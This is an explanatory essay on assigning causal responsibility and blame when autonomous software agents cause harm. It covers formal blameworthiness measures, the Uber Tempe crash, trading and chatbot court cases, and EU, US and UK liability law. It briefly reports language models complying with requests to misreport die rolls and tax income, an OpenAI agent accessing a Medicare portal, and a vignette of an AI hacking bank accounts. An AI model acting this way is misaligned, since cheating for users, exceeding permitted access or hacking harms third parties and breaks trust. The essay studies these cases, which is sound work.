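The distinction between agents and objects can affect the result first through beliefs. An integrator can usually estimate how often a motor fails, but not how often a planner will choose a dangerous route. The two components can therefore have the same degree of responsibility for a collision while the people behind them have very different degrees of blame. The same can happen with two objects, such as a motor and a camera that keeps learning.

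### What else they could have done

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which they accept are necessary for moral judgements. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add both. They compare what someone did with each thing they could have done instead. Let δ be how much less likely the harm would have been under the alternative, and c how much more the alternative would have cost. Then

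blameworthiness = δ × (N − c)/N

The person's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative. N is larger than any of the costs and determines how much cost counts as an excuse, which is very little when N is very large.

If the integrator has read the report and now expects a 30 per cent chance of a collision this year, it could fit a second camera or stop using the vehicle.

| Alternative | Chance of a collision | Extra cost | Blameworthiness if N = 10 | Blameworthiness if N = 100 |
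|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a second camera | 5% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.245 |
| Stop using the vehicle | 0% | 9 | 0.03 | 0.273 |

With N at 10, the integrator's blameworthiness is 0.20, and its main failing is not fitting a second camera. With N at 100, its blameworthiness is 0.273, and its main failing is running the vehicle at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that how much cost should excuse is somewhat subjective, but anyone using the formula must at least state their answer by choosing N.

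Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness has a more serious problem with groups. In one of their examples, so many people fish that the stocks collapse. Each can say, perhaps correctly, that the others would have overfished anyway, so stopping would have made almost no difference. Each person's blameworthiness is then close to 0, even though together they could easily have prevented the collapse. Something similar could happen in the yard if six departments each demanded faster deliveries until the vehicles had no time to slow down for people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose treating the group as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1, and then dividing that blameworthiness among its members, possibly with Chockler and Halpern's measure. They leave the details to further research.

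### Intentions, and whether a planner has beliefs

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intention. Roughly, someone intends an outcome of their action if they wouldn't have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome.

Suppose the planner gives a route 10 points for arriving on time, and takes off 1 for extra battery use and 3 for startling workers. A short cut past the paint shop scores 6. The usual route arrives late and scores 0, so the planner takes the short cut. An investigator can find out what it was aiming at by fixing one result at a time:

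- If the package would arrive on time whatever the planner did, the usual route would score 10 and the planner would take it.
- If the workers would be startled whatever the planner did, the usual route would score −3 and the planner would still take the short cut.

By this test, the planner intended to arrive on time and did not intend to startle anyone.

The full definition of intention has to cover people with more than one sufficient reason to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb at a table where two people are having lunch. He wants both dead and would have planted it to kill either one alone. Neither death was necessary to his decision, so under the simple test he intended neither. They therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, once fixed, would leave him no reason to act, and that set contains both deaths.

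As with causes, whether someone intended an outcome depends on how the model is drawn. In one variant of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model treats the man being hit and his death as separate events, she intended him to be hit but not to die. If it treats them as one event, she intended his death.

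A simple motor has no options, estimates or scores to use in these calculations, whereas the route planner may have all three. The motor's actions can't be intended, because the definition requires that at least one other action was possible. The planner's estimates count as beliefs in the formulas, which require only a probability for each way the world might be and a value for each outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner even expect autonomous agents to apply the definitions to their own choices. But calculating that the planner's blameworthiness is 0.2 wouldn't show that it understands right and wrong, or has anything else that philosophers require for moral responsibility.

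The planner's estimates are more useful as evidence about the people who set it up. Suppose it logged a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone and took the route anyway to save 20 seconds. Then somebody chose weights that made 20 seconds worth that risk, or failed to check them. If it logged a zero chance, the investigator should look instead at the camera, or at how the planner predicts where people will walk. A language model is harder to examine this way, because it may output a probability that played no part in its choice.

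The integrator also can't rely on its planner's estimates to defend itself. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wouldn't judge a drunk driver by his own belief that he was safe to drive. If a firm were judged by its planner's estimates, it could lower its blameworthiness by installing an overconfident planner.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if needed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes in detail what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

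| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other" again, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and began a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
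| 0.2 | The pause ended, and the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it never determined that she was crossing the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the car would brake as hard as the software allowed only if that could prevent the collision, not if it would only reduce the speed of impact.

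According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the original software's failure has degree of responsibility 1.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this braking turned on, in 20 variations of how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. If the variations are equally likely, the disabled braking's expected degree of responsibility for the collision is 17/20, or 0.85. It is probably higher for her death, since people often survive being hit at such low speeds. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which favours its own product, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on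 a test track with a dummy.

Uber's engineers treated Volvo's braking system, which they had bought with the car, as an object whose behaviour was fixed. They disabled it because its radar used the same frequencies as theirs and because the car's brake module could not choose between commands from two systems. These were real technical problems, but the NTSB concluded that disabling the system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

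The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. Her inattention therefore also has degree 1, or close to it.

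So does Herzberg's decision to cross there, which shows that this measure is very different from blame. The NTSB thought drugs had possibly impaired her judgement.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

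Chockler and Halpern's measure does not support putting the operator first. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's could, because watching the road would have taken her almost no effort. But Uber also had cheap alternatives. It had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from cameras that could show whether they were paying attention. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, began monitoring attention in real time and made Volvo's braking available during automated driving, so none of these measures can have been prohibitively expensive.

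Uber also had reason to expect the danger. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and its training covered such situations. The company's choices raised the risk on every trip, not just on the operator's own trips, as her choice did. Uber therefore seems at least as blameworthy as she was, though an exact comparison would need a probability for each precaution.

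The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. The criminal courts punished only the operator. The NTSB had named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed the company's failings as contributing factors.

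People at Uber had decided that the software in the Tempe crash should discard its tracking records, pause before emergency braking and account for pedestrians only at crosswalks. The software did not learn this behavior on the road, so the crash is a poor example of a responsibility gap, though it is sometimes used as one.

### Finding the faulty agent automatically

The NTSB took 20 months to publish its report on one crash. A firm that runs several language models together, with one reading messages, another planning and a third checking the result, may have many failures to explain every day. Each failure leaves a long written record, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent at fault.

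*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for testing such methods. It contains records of 184 failures from 127 systems, each made up of several language models. Some of the systems were designed by people and others were generated by algorithms. For each failure, annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, and explained in plain language what went wrong. A method reads the record and must name the same agent and step. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases, but the right step in only 14.2 per cent. The methods used language models from early 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

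The labels also simplify the problem by naming only one agent. Suppose a driver asks for a delivery to dock 4. The message reader records dock 14, the planner doesn't notice that dock 14 is closed, and the checker approves the plan. A correction by any of the three would have prevented the failure, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. An annotator might choose the message reader because it made the first mistake, or the checker because its job was to catch mistakes. A method that names the other one would lose a mark for a reasonable answer.

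Engineers can rerun a software task that failed, which they can't do with a car crash. They can correct a single step, leave everything before it unchanged, and see whether the task now succeeds. Because language models often choose their words partly at random, engineers need to repeat the test several times. If the original step leads to failure in 18 runs out of 20 and the corrected step in 4 out of 20, the correction lowers the chance of failure from 90 to 20 per cent. That difference of 0.7 is δ in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula.

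Engineers can test all three agents this way and get a figure for each, without having to blame just one. The best repair may be outside all three agents. A simple rule that rejects any closed dock would have stopped the delivery to dock 14, whichever agent made the mistake.

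## How does the law treat fixed programs and agents?

Engineers can rerun a failed software task to find out which component to repair, but a court has to decide who bears the loss. That decision may depend on what someone knew, which is hard to establish when two programs made a deal without anyone monitoring them.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a deal of this kind. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so other traders could find a price. A program called the Quoter placed these offers automatically, using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter. The program could no longer get outside prices, so it stopped placing orders to trade Ethereum (ETH) for Bitcoin (BTC).

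Over the next six days, the exchange ran short of offers. B2C2, another firm on the exchange, traded with software that Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had designed almost alone. The software worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It couldn't run without a starting price, so Boonen had given it a fallback of 10 BTC for 1 ETH, far above the market rate of about 0.04 BTC.

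On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two traders who had borrowed ETH might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ETH for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 received more than 3,000 BTC for ETH that would normally have sold for about 12 BTC. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

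### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release someone from a contract if they were mistaken about a fundamental term. In Singapore, the contract is void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside if the other party only ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

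In law, an agent is someone who acts for a principal and can commit the principal to a contract. At the trial, Quoine suggested treating the programs as legal agents with the knowledge of their programmers. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) reports that the judge refused to treat them as agents because they did only what people had programmed them to do. He did accept that the programmer's knowledge was relevant. He compared the software to a kitchen blender. For a blender, a court would consider the intention of the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on, but for trading software it has to consider the intention of the programmer, who decided much earlier how the software would work.

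Four of the five appeal judges agreed, reasoning that a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so a court can work back from the output to the person who programmed it. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. They also counted anything that he or whoever ran the software learned before the trades. Otherwise a firm could notice a fault in the exchange and leave its program running to profit from it.

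Boonen had first set the fallback at "a very high number", then reduced it to 50 and finally to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he never saw a trade at that price as a real possibility. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim. However, the majority had found that the traders were mistaken only about whether the exchange was working, not about the terms of the trades. It then assumed a relevant mistake in order to examine Boonen's knowledge, so its reasoning about programmers is weaker as a precedent.

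Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, objected that Boonen could hardly have known about a mistake that hadn't happened yet. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. The evidence on this was unusually clear, because at 6.15 the next morning B2C2 sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since B2C2 would lose only a windfall and nobody else had relied on them.

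The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human check that the traders had chosen to do without. Under Quoine's terms, filled orders were also irreversible. Quoine had said on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this statement wasn't part of the agreement. Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, but the majority's rule lets traders know in advance which trades will stand, and an exchange that wants the power to cancel can write it into its terms.

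### When nobody chose the response

B2C2's software would count as an agent under the plain definition, because it ran continuously, placed orders without waiting for a request and worked towards a goal. The judges relied on the fact that the designer had settled the software's responses before it started running, but they were not distinguishing agents from objects.

The judgment also describes a deterministic program as one that can't develop its own responses to changing conditions. B2C2's software fitted both descriptions, but a program can fit one without the other. A neural network with frozen weights and no random element always gives the same output for the same input, yet no programmer chose its responses. A program that picks at random from three prices on a list is not deterministic, even though its programmer chose all three. The majority's method requires a person who chose the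 response, because the court has to ask why they chose it.

Suppose the factory lets a language model sell its old delivery vehicles. A buyer mistakenly offers 250 times what a vehicle is worth, and the model accepts. Nobody at the factory saw the offer, and the model's developer has never heard of the factory. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article about the Singapore decision in Quoine's case, uses the term "Knowledge Issue" for the problem of whose mental state matters in such a situation. The trial judge left that problem for later courts and expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A lecture on the UK Supreme Court's website similarly contrasts algorithms, which still have human agency in the background, with computers that generate their own solutions.

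A court could look at what the sales manager knew, since the majority's rule already covers the person running the software, but she would have known nothing if she was asleep. Mance's test would work without any change, because any reasonable seller would have recognised a typing error. This practical advantage of the dissent mattered less in 2017, when there was a programmer to question. British judges have been optimistic about such cases. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) quotes a 2018 UK Supreme Court judgment that courts used to finding a company's "governing mind" will manage to do the same for robots, but adds that no UK court had yet had to try.

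### A chatbot's wrong answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim without having to examine anyone's state of mind. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 in total and then applied for the reduced fare. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

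Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase that news reports often attribute to the airline itself. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, for which the airline was responsible. The argument would have been odd even if a human employee had given the information, since employers are normally liable for what their staff tell customers at work.

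The claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, in which someone loses money by reasonably relying on a false or misleading statement made carelessly. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need to know whether it followed a script or composed its own answers. Determinism mattered in the Singapore case because the doctrine of mistake depends on knowledge, whereas this claim depended on whether the airline had been careless.

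The Air Canada ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but it didn't explain what reasonable care would have involved. If a company had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still gave a wrong answer, the customer might lose a negligence claim.

### The AI Act's definition

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes rules that people write from behaviour that a machine works out. It applies only to "AI systems", under a definition that has applied since February 2025. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that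 automatically carry out rules defined only by people.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system needs little autonomy to qualify. A person can enter every input, as long as the system produces the output by itself. Adaptiveness is optional, because the AI Act says only that a system "may" have it. Whether something is an AI system therefore depends mostly on inference, which the Commission says happens partly while the system is being built. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails counts even if it no longer learns. So does a neural network with frozen weights, whether or not anyone would call it an agent.

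Some systems that contain rules written by people also meet the Act's definition. The Commission's examples include search and optimisation methods, and early medical expert systems, which used knowledge encoded from doctors to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. The distinction seems to be between rules that specify what to do and rules from which the machine has to work something out. That would put the vehicle's reversing routine outside the definition and its route planner inside.

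| Component | Engineering definition of 2020 | AI Act definition |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | Object | Outside |
| Bought-in camera with trained recognition software | Object | Inside, because it learned from data |
| Reversing routine | Fits neither kind well | Outside, because people wrote every rule |
| Planner that searches a map | Agent | Probably inside |
| B2C2's trading software | Agent, if its own team classified it | Probably outside |

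The last two rows are uncertain because the guidelines are hard to apply consistently. The Commission excludes some uses of linear regression, a simple statistical method that learns from data, because such systems have only a limited ability to analyse patterns and adjust their output. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems* lists classical heuristics and simple prediction systems as other exclusions. A planner that uses rules of thumb to search its map could arguably be included or excluded. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised the draft examples for having no obvious underlying logic and for magnifying a contradiction in recital 12 about human-written rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

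The definition determines whether the Act's duties apply, for example to a system's provider, but not who must compensate a worker the vehicle injures.

### Who pays under the new product rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover products placed on the market before then. Member states must write the new rules into national law. An injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

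The new directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A firm that puts such software into a commercial product can still be liable for that product.

The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale when judging whether it is defective. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within their control.

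Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner learns to drive across the strip where the workers take their break, and the vehicle hits one of them. If the vehicle was defective, the injured worker can claim compensation from a company without proving that any engineer foresaw the route. This is true whichever side is right in the moral argument over responsibility gaps.

The manufacturer may still have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. Showing that its own engineers failed to discover the defect isn't enough. A firm that knows its planner learns from journey times alone would probably struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the risk to people on the fastest route.

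Now suppose the accident happened because the bought-in camera failed to recognise the worker. She can claim the full amount from the integrator, which made the finished vehicle, or from the camera's manufacturer if a defect in the camera made the vehicle defective. The two firms must then divide the cost between themselves. The camera's manufacturer has a defence if the vehicle's design or the integrator's instructions caused the defect, for example if the integrator mounted the camera behind a bumper that blocked half its view. An integrator can agree by contract not to recover money from a small firm that supplied defective software.

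The same rules apply to a route planner that the integrator buys complete, so a court doesn't have to decide whether such a component is an agent or an object, a question that Harel and colleagues set aside in a footnote. The court does have to decide whether the planner was defective or the integrator misused it. If the supplier said that the planner needed an up-to-date map and the integrator never provided one, the integrator may be entirely at fault.

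The directive protects only people, not companies, and it excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. If a wrong turn ruins a load of chemicals, the plant's owner has to rely on its contract with the manufacturer or on other law.

### Blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute defines AI much as the EU does, referring to autonomy and inference.

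AB 316 doesn't by itself make anyone liable. A defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The makers of the learning planner couldn't defend themselves in a California court by saying only that the planner chose the route by itself, but they could argue that no reasonable engineer would have expected it to choose that route. The two arguments may rest on much the same evidence, and courts will have to decide how far to allow the second.

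Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must accept responsibility for how a vehicle drives before the government authorises it as self-driving. This "authorised self-driving entity" will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. They still have other duties, including insuring the car, and must take over if the system gives them a proper warning.

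Regulators can fine the company, order it to correct a problem or withdraw the authorisation. The company can also commit separate offences by giving false safety information or withholding it, but it doesn't simply take the driver's place in a criminal court. An earlier law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate accident victims first and lets it recover the money afterwards from whoever was at fault. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so British drivers can't yet generally rely on it.

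Such a scheme would not have helped the operator in the Tempe crash. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, and Uber had put her in the car to monitor a system still under development. The Act protects people from blame for decisions they weren't supposed to supervise, so it does much less for someone whose job is to supervise a machine that rarely needs it.

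A developer may also have to answer publicly for its agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, and OpenAI testified about the incident in October. Testifying made the company accountable for what its system did, but didn't establish that the company was liable.

### Why the vehicle always stops

Liability also affects which decisions a manufacturer leaves to an agent. In Harel and colleagues' example, the chemical plant's owner might want the vehicle to pass a stop sign when the manufacturer forbids it. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that passing the sign saves the plant €200 on an urgent delivery but adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a €5 million accident. The expected cost of the accident is €50, so the owner would gain on average by passing the sign.

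The manufacturer gets none of the €200 and may have to pay most or all of the €5 million. It therefore saves money by replacing the planner's decision with a fixed rule that the vehicle always stops. The planner then never weighs urgency against risk, even though it could. This may be good, because the workers who cross at the sign don't get any of the €200 either, and a simple rule is much easier to test.

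The plant's owner could offer to pay for any accident, and the manufacturer could add a setting that lets the owner decide when the vehicle may pass the sign. The setting would create a record of who took the risk. But a private agreement can't stop an injured worker from claiming against the manufacturer under the EU directive or make an illegal manoeuvre legal. The manufacturer would also have to trust the owner to have enough money to pay when a claim arrived.

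A rule that held a firm responsible only for responses its programmers chose would push manufacturers in the opposite direction, because a firm could reduce its liability by leaving awkward decisions to a system that learns. An instruction such as "pass the sign if the delivery is urgent" is clear evidence of what the programmer intended, and there is much less evidence when a planner learns to pass the sign from a record of late deliveries. AB 316 and the EU directive both weaken this incentive, because neither lets a firm escape liability merely by showing that the machine worked out the response itself.

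### Should an agent be a legal person?

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, and Lord Hodge, a UK Supreme Court judge, has suggested that AI systems could be too. According to Legal Futures' *Let robots own property, Supreme Court justice suggests*, he saw "no reason in principle why the law cannot create such personality", although doing so would take new legislation. He pointed out that English law has recognised one-person companies as separate persons since 1897, and has also recognised that a ruined temple, little more than a pile of stones, was a legal person under Indian law.

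These examples show that a legal person doesn't need a mind, so arguments about whether a planner understands right and wrong can't rule out making it a legal person. They don't show that doing so would be useful. In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good the damage they cause. In 2020, however, it concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality, reasoning that harm from them nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI systems as persons.

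One practical objection to treating the delivery vehicle's planner as a legal person is that somebody would have to give it funds before it could pay for an accident, and a manufacturer would have reason to give it as little as possible. Companies already limit their losses through subsidiaries with few assets, but a subsidiary at least has directors whom a court can question and sometimes punish.

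Legislators could require every electronic person to carry insurance, which would cover damages it had no money to pay. But the manufacturer or owner would have to pay the premiums, and a law could just as easily require them to insure themselves, as British law does for cars. Even if nobody could find an agent's owner, the agent could pay only if it had money that a court could reach. Legal personality might still make it simpler for an agent to hold property or enter into contracts, which was closer to Hodge's concern than accidents were.

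Treating a chatbot as a separate legal person could leave an ordinary customer unable to recover money. If Air Canada's chatbot had been a legal person and solely responsible for its own statements, Moffatt would have had to recover $650.88 from it, and it would have had no money unless Air Canada had provided some.

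## Do people act and blame differently when they delegate to an agent?

A firm might leave awkward decisions to a machine to reduce its liability. People did something similar in experiments where they stood to gain only a few cents and faced no risk of a lawsuit. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report die rolls. Far more of them cheated when they could give a machine a broad goal than when they had to write rules for it.

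### Rules, examples and goals

Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported the results, and earned one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways:

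- With rules, they entered the number the machine should report for each face of the die.
- With examples, they chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine. One set was honest, one sometimes exaggerated, and one reported a six every time.
- With a goal, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In the second study, with 801 people, those in the machine groups could report for themselves instead of delegating, and about half delegated. The results were almost the same.

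| Who or what reported | People in the first study | People in the second study | Honest (both studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 152 | 205 | About 95% |
| Machine, with rules | 142 | 104 | About 75% |
| Machine, with examples | 150 | 103 | About 50% |
| Machine, with a goal | 153 | 99 | About 15% |

A rule fixes the machine's behaviour before it receives a roll, so someone who wants to cheat has to enter something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". Someone who sets the dial to "profit" leaves the machine to choose the false numbers. In the factory yard, a site manager might refuse to write a rule that sends vehicles across an occupied walkway, but be willing to turn up a setting called "speed".

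The machine behind the dial was hardly an agent, though. Its program converted the dial setting into a target total between 35 and 60, then changed randomly chosen reports until the reports added up to that total. The delivery vehicle's route planner does much more. The experiment varied how much people had to spell out, and the effect appeared even with this simple program.

### Why did they cheat more?

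Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make people feel less bad about cheating, because they can avoid telling the machine exactly how to cheat. The results fit this explanation. Because the first study assigned people at random, its results can't be explained by dishonest people preferring the dial. People who chose among sets of examples probably understood them, since most people in a separate group correctly predicted what a machine trained on each set would do.

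But the three methods differed in other ways too. Only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, and the five middle ones all counted as partial cheating. Someone who picked a position at random would have counted as honest 14 per cent of the time, close to the actual figure of 15 per cent. Random choice would have counted as honest 33 per cent of the time with examples and almost never with rules. The main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reports instead, but people who set the dial to a middle position without much thought would also have produced inflated reports.

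The dial may also have suggested that maximising profit was an acceptable goal, because the experimenters had printed that goal on it. Nobody used a dial to fill in their own reports or to instruct another person, so the first two studies can't separate the effect of delegating to a machine from the effect of using a dial.

The moral-cost explanation doesn't easily explain the result with rules. Participants couldn't be vague when they delegated through rules, yet honesty still fell from 95 to 75 per cent, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected. Perhaps people find it easier to cheat through an intermediary, or to decide on a lie before seeing the roll. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers had no clear interpretation.

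### Agents that could refuse

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one for a human agent and one for a language model. The participants themselves reported that about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The study found no good evidence that they asked for more cheating from the model than from the person.

Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the writers' instructions and paid them a bonus for reporting what the writer wanted. Many refused when told to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing lost them money, while language models usually complied. The difference remained when people received instructions meant for a model and the model received instructions meant for people, so the wording can't explain it.

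A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. People earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent. The difference is small, but it could add up across a whole tax system. Over the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat fully, while the models complied with about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

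Wooldridge distinguishes agents from objects by who decides whether to act on a request. By that test, the people behaved like agents, and the models were closer to objects whose methods anyone could call. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instruction. General reminders about fairness worked less well for most of the models. The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not apply to current ones.

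Delegation can make people behave better as well as worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an improvement in a game where a group risks losing its money if its members contribute too little. People also delegate selfishly to other people, not just to machines. The same paper describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who delegated the sharing of money to others tended to choose those who gave away the least.

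### Blame when a driver and a car share control

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who was supposed to correct mistakes. One driver was a human and the other a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. For the machine, they rated either the car or its manufacturer.

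In some stories the main driver was on a safe course, and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. The backup scored 64 points higher than the main driver in the first study and 58 points higher in the second. Whether the backup was the human or the machine made no reliable difference.

In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, so both were at fault. People blamed the human more in all five studies, but the size of the difference varied widely.

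| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|
| First | 786 | 16.9 |
| Second | 382 | 17.5 |
| Third, where the car had to hit either one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Fourth, with realistic news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| Fifth, with similar articles and a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The gap arose mainly because people blamed the machine less when a human was also involved. In the second study, the machine scored 76 when driving alone, 60 with a human backup, and 49 as the backup for a human. Awad and colleagues leave open why this happens.

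They warn that juries may be too lenient towards manufacturers when both drivers err. The effect's direction is consistent enough to take seriously, but a difference of 2.6 points out of 100 is weak evidence that a jury would reach a different verdict. The news articles can't explain the drop from 10.7 points, because the fourth study used them too.

### Who chose the harmful method?

Awad and colleagues varied who was driving, while Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI system decided for itself. About 160 people each read one of three versions of a story in which the system makes money by hacking bank accounts, and rated blame from 0 to 100.

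| What the user decided | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| To make money, by unspecified means | 50 | 74 |
| Neither the goal nor the means | 49 | 73 |

Blame shifted towards the AI when it chose the method, but hardly changed when it also chose the goal. This seems to support Foster's emphasis on who works out the course of action. But the user asks for a crime in the first version and makes an innocent request in the second, so the shift could come from the user's intentions as much as from the AI's autonomy.

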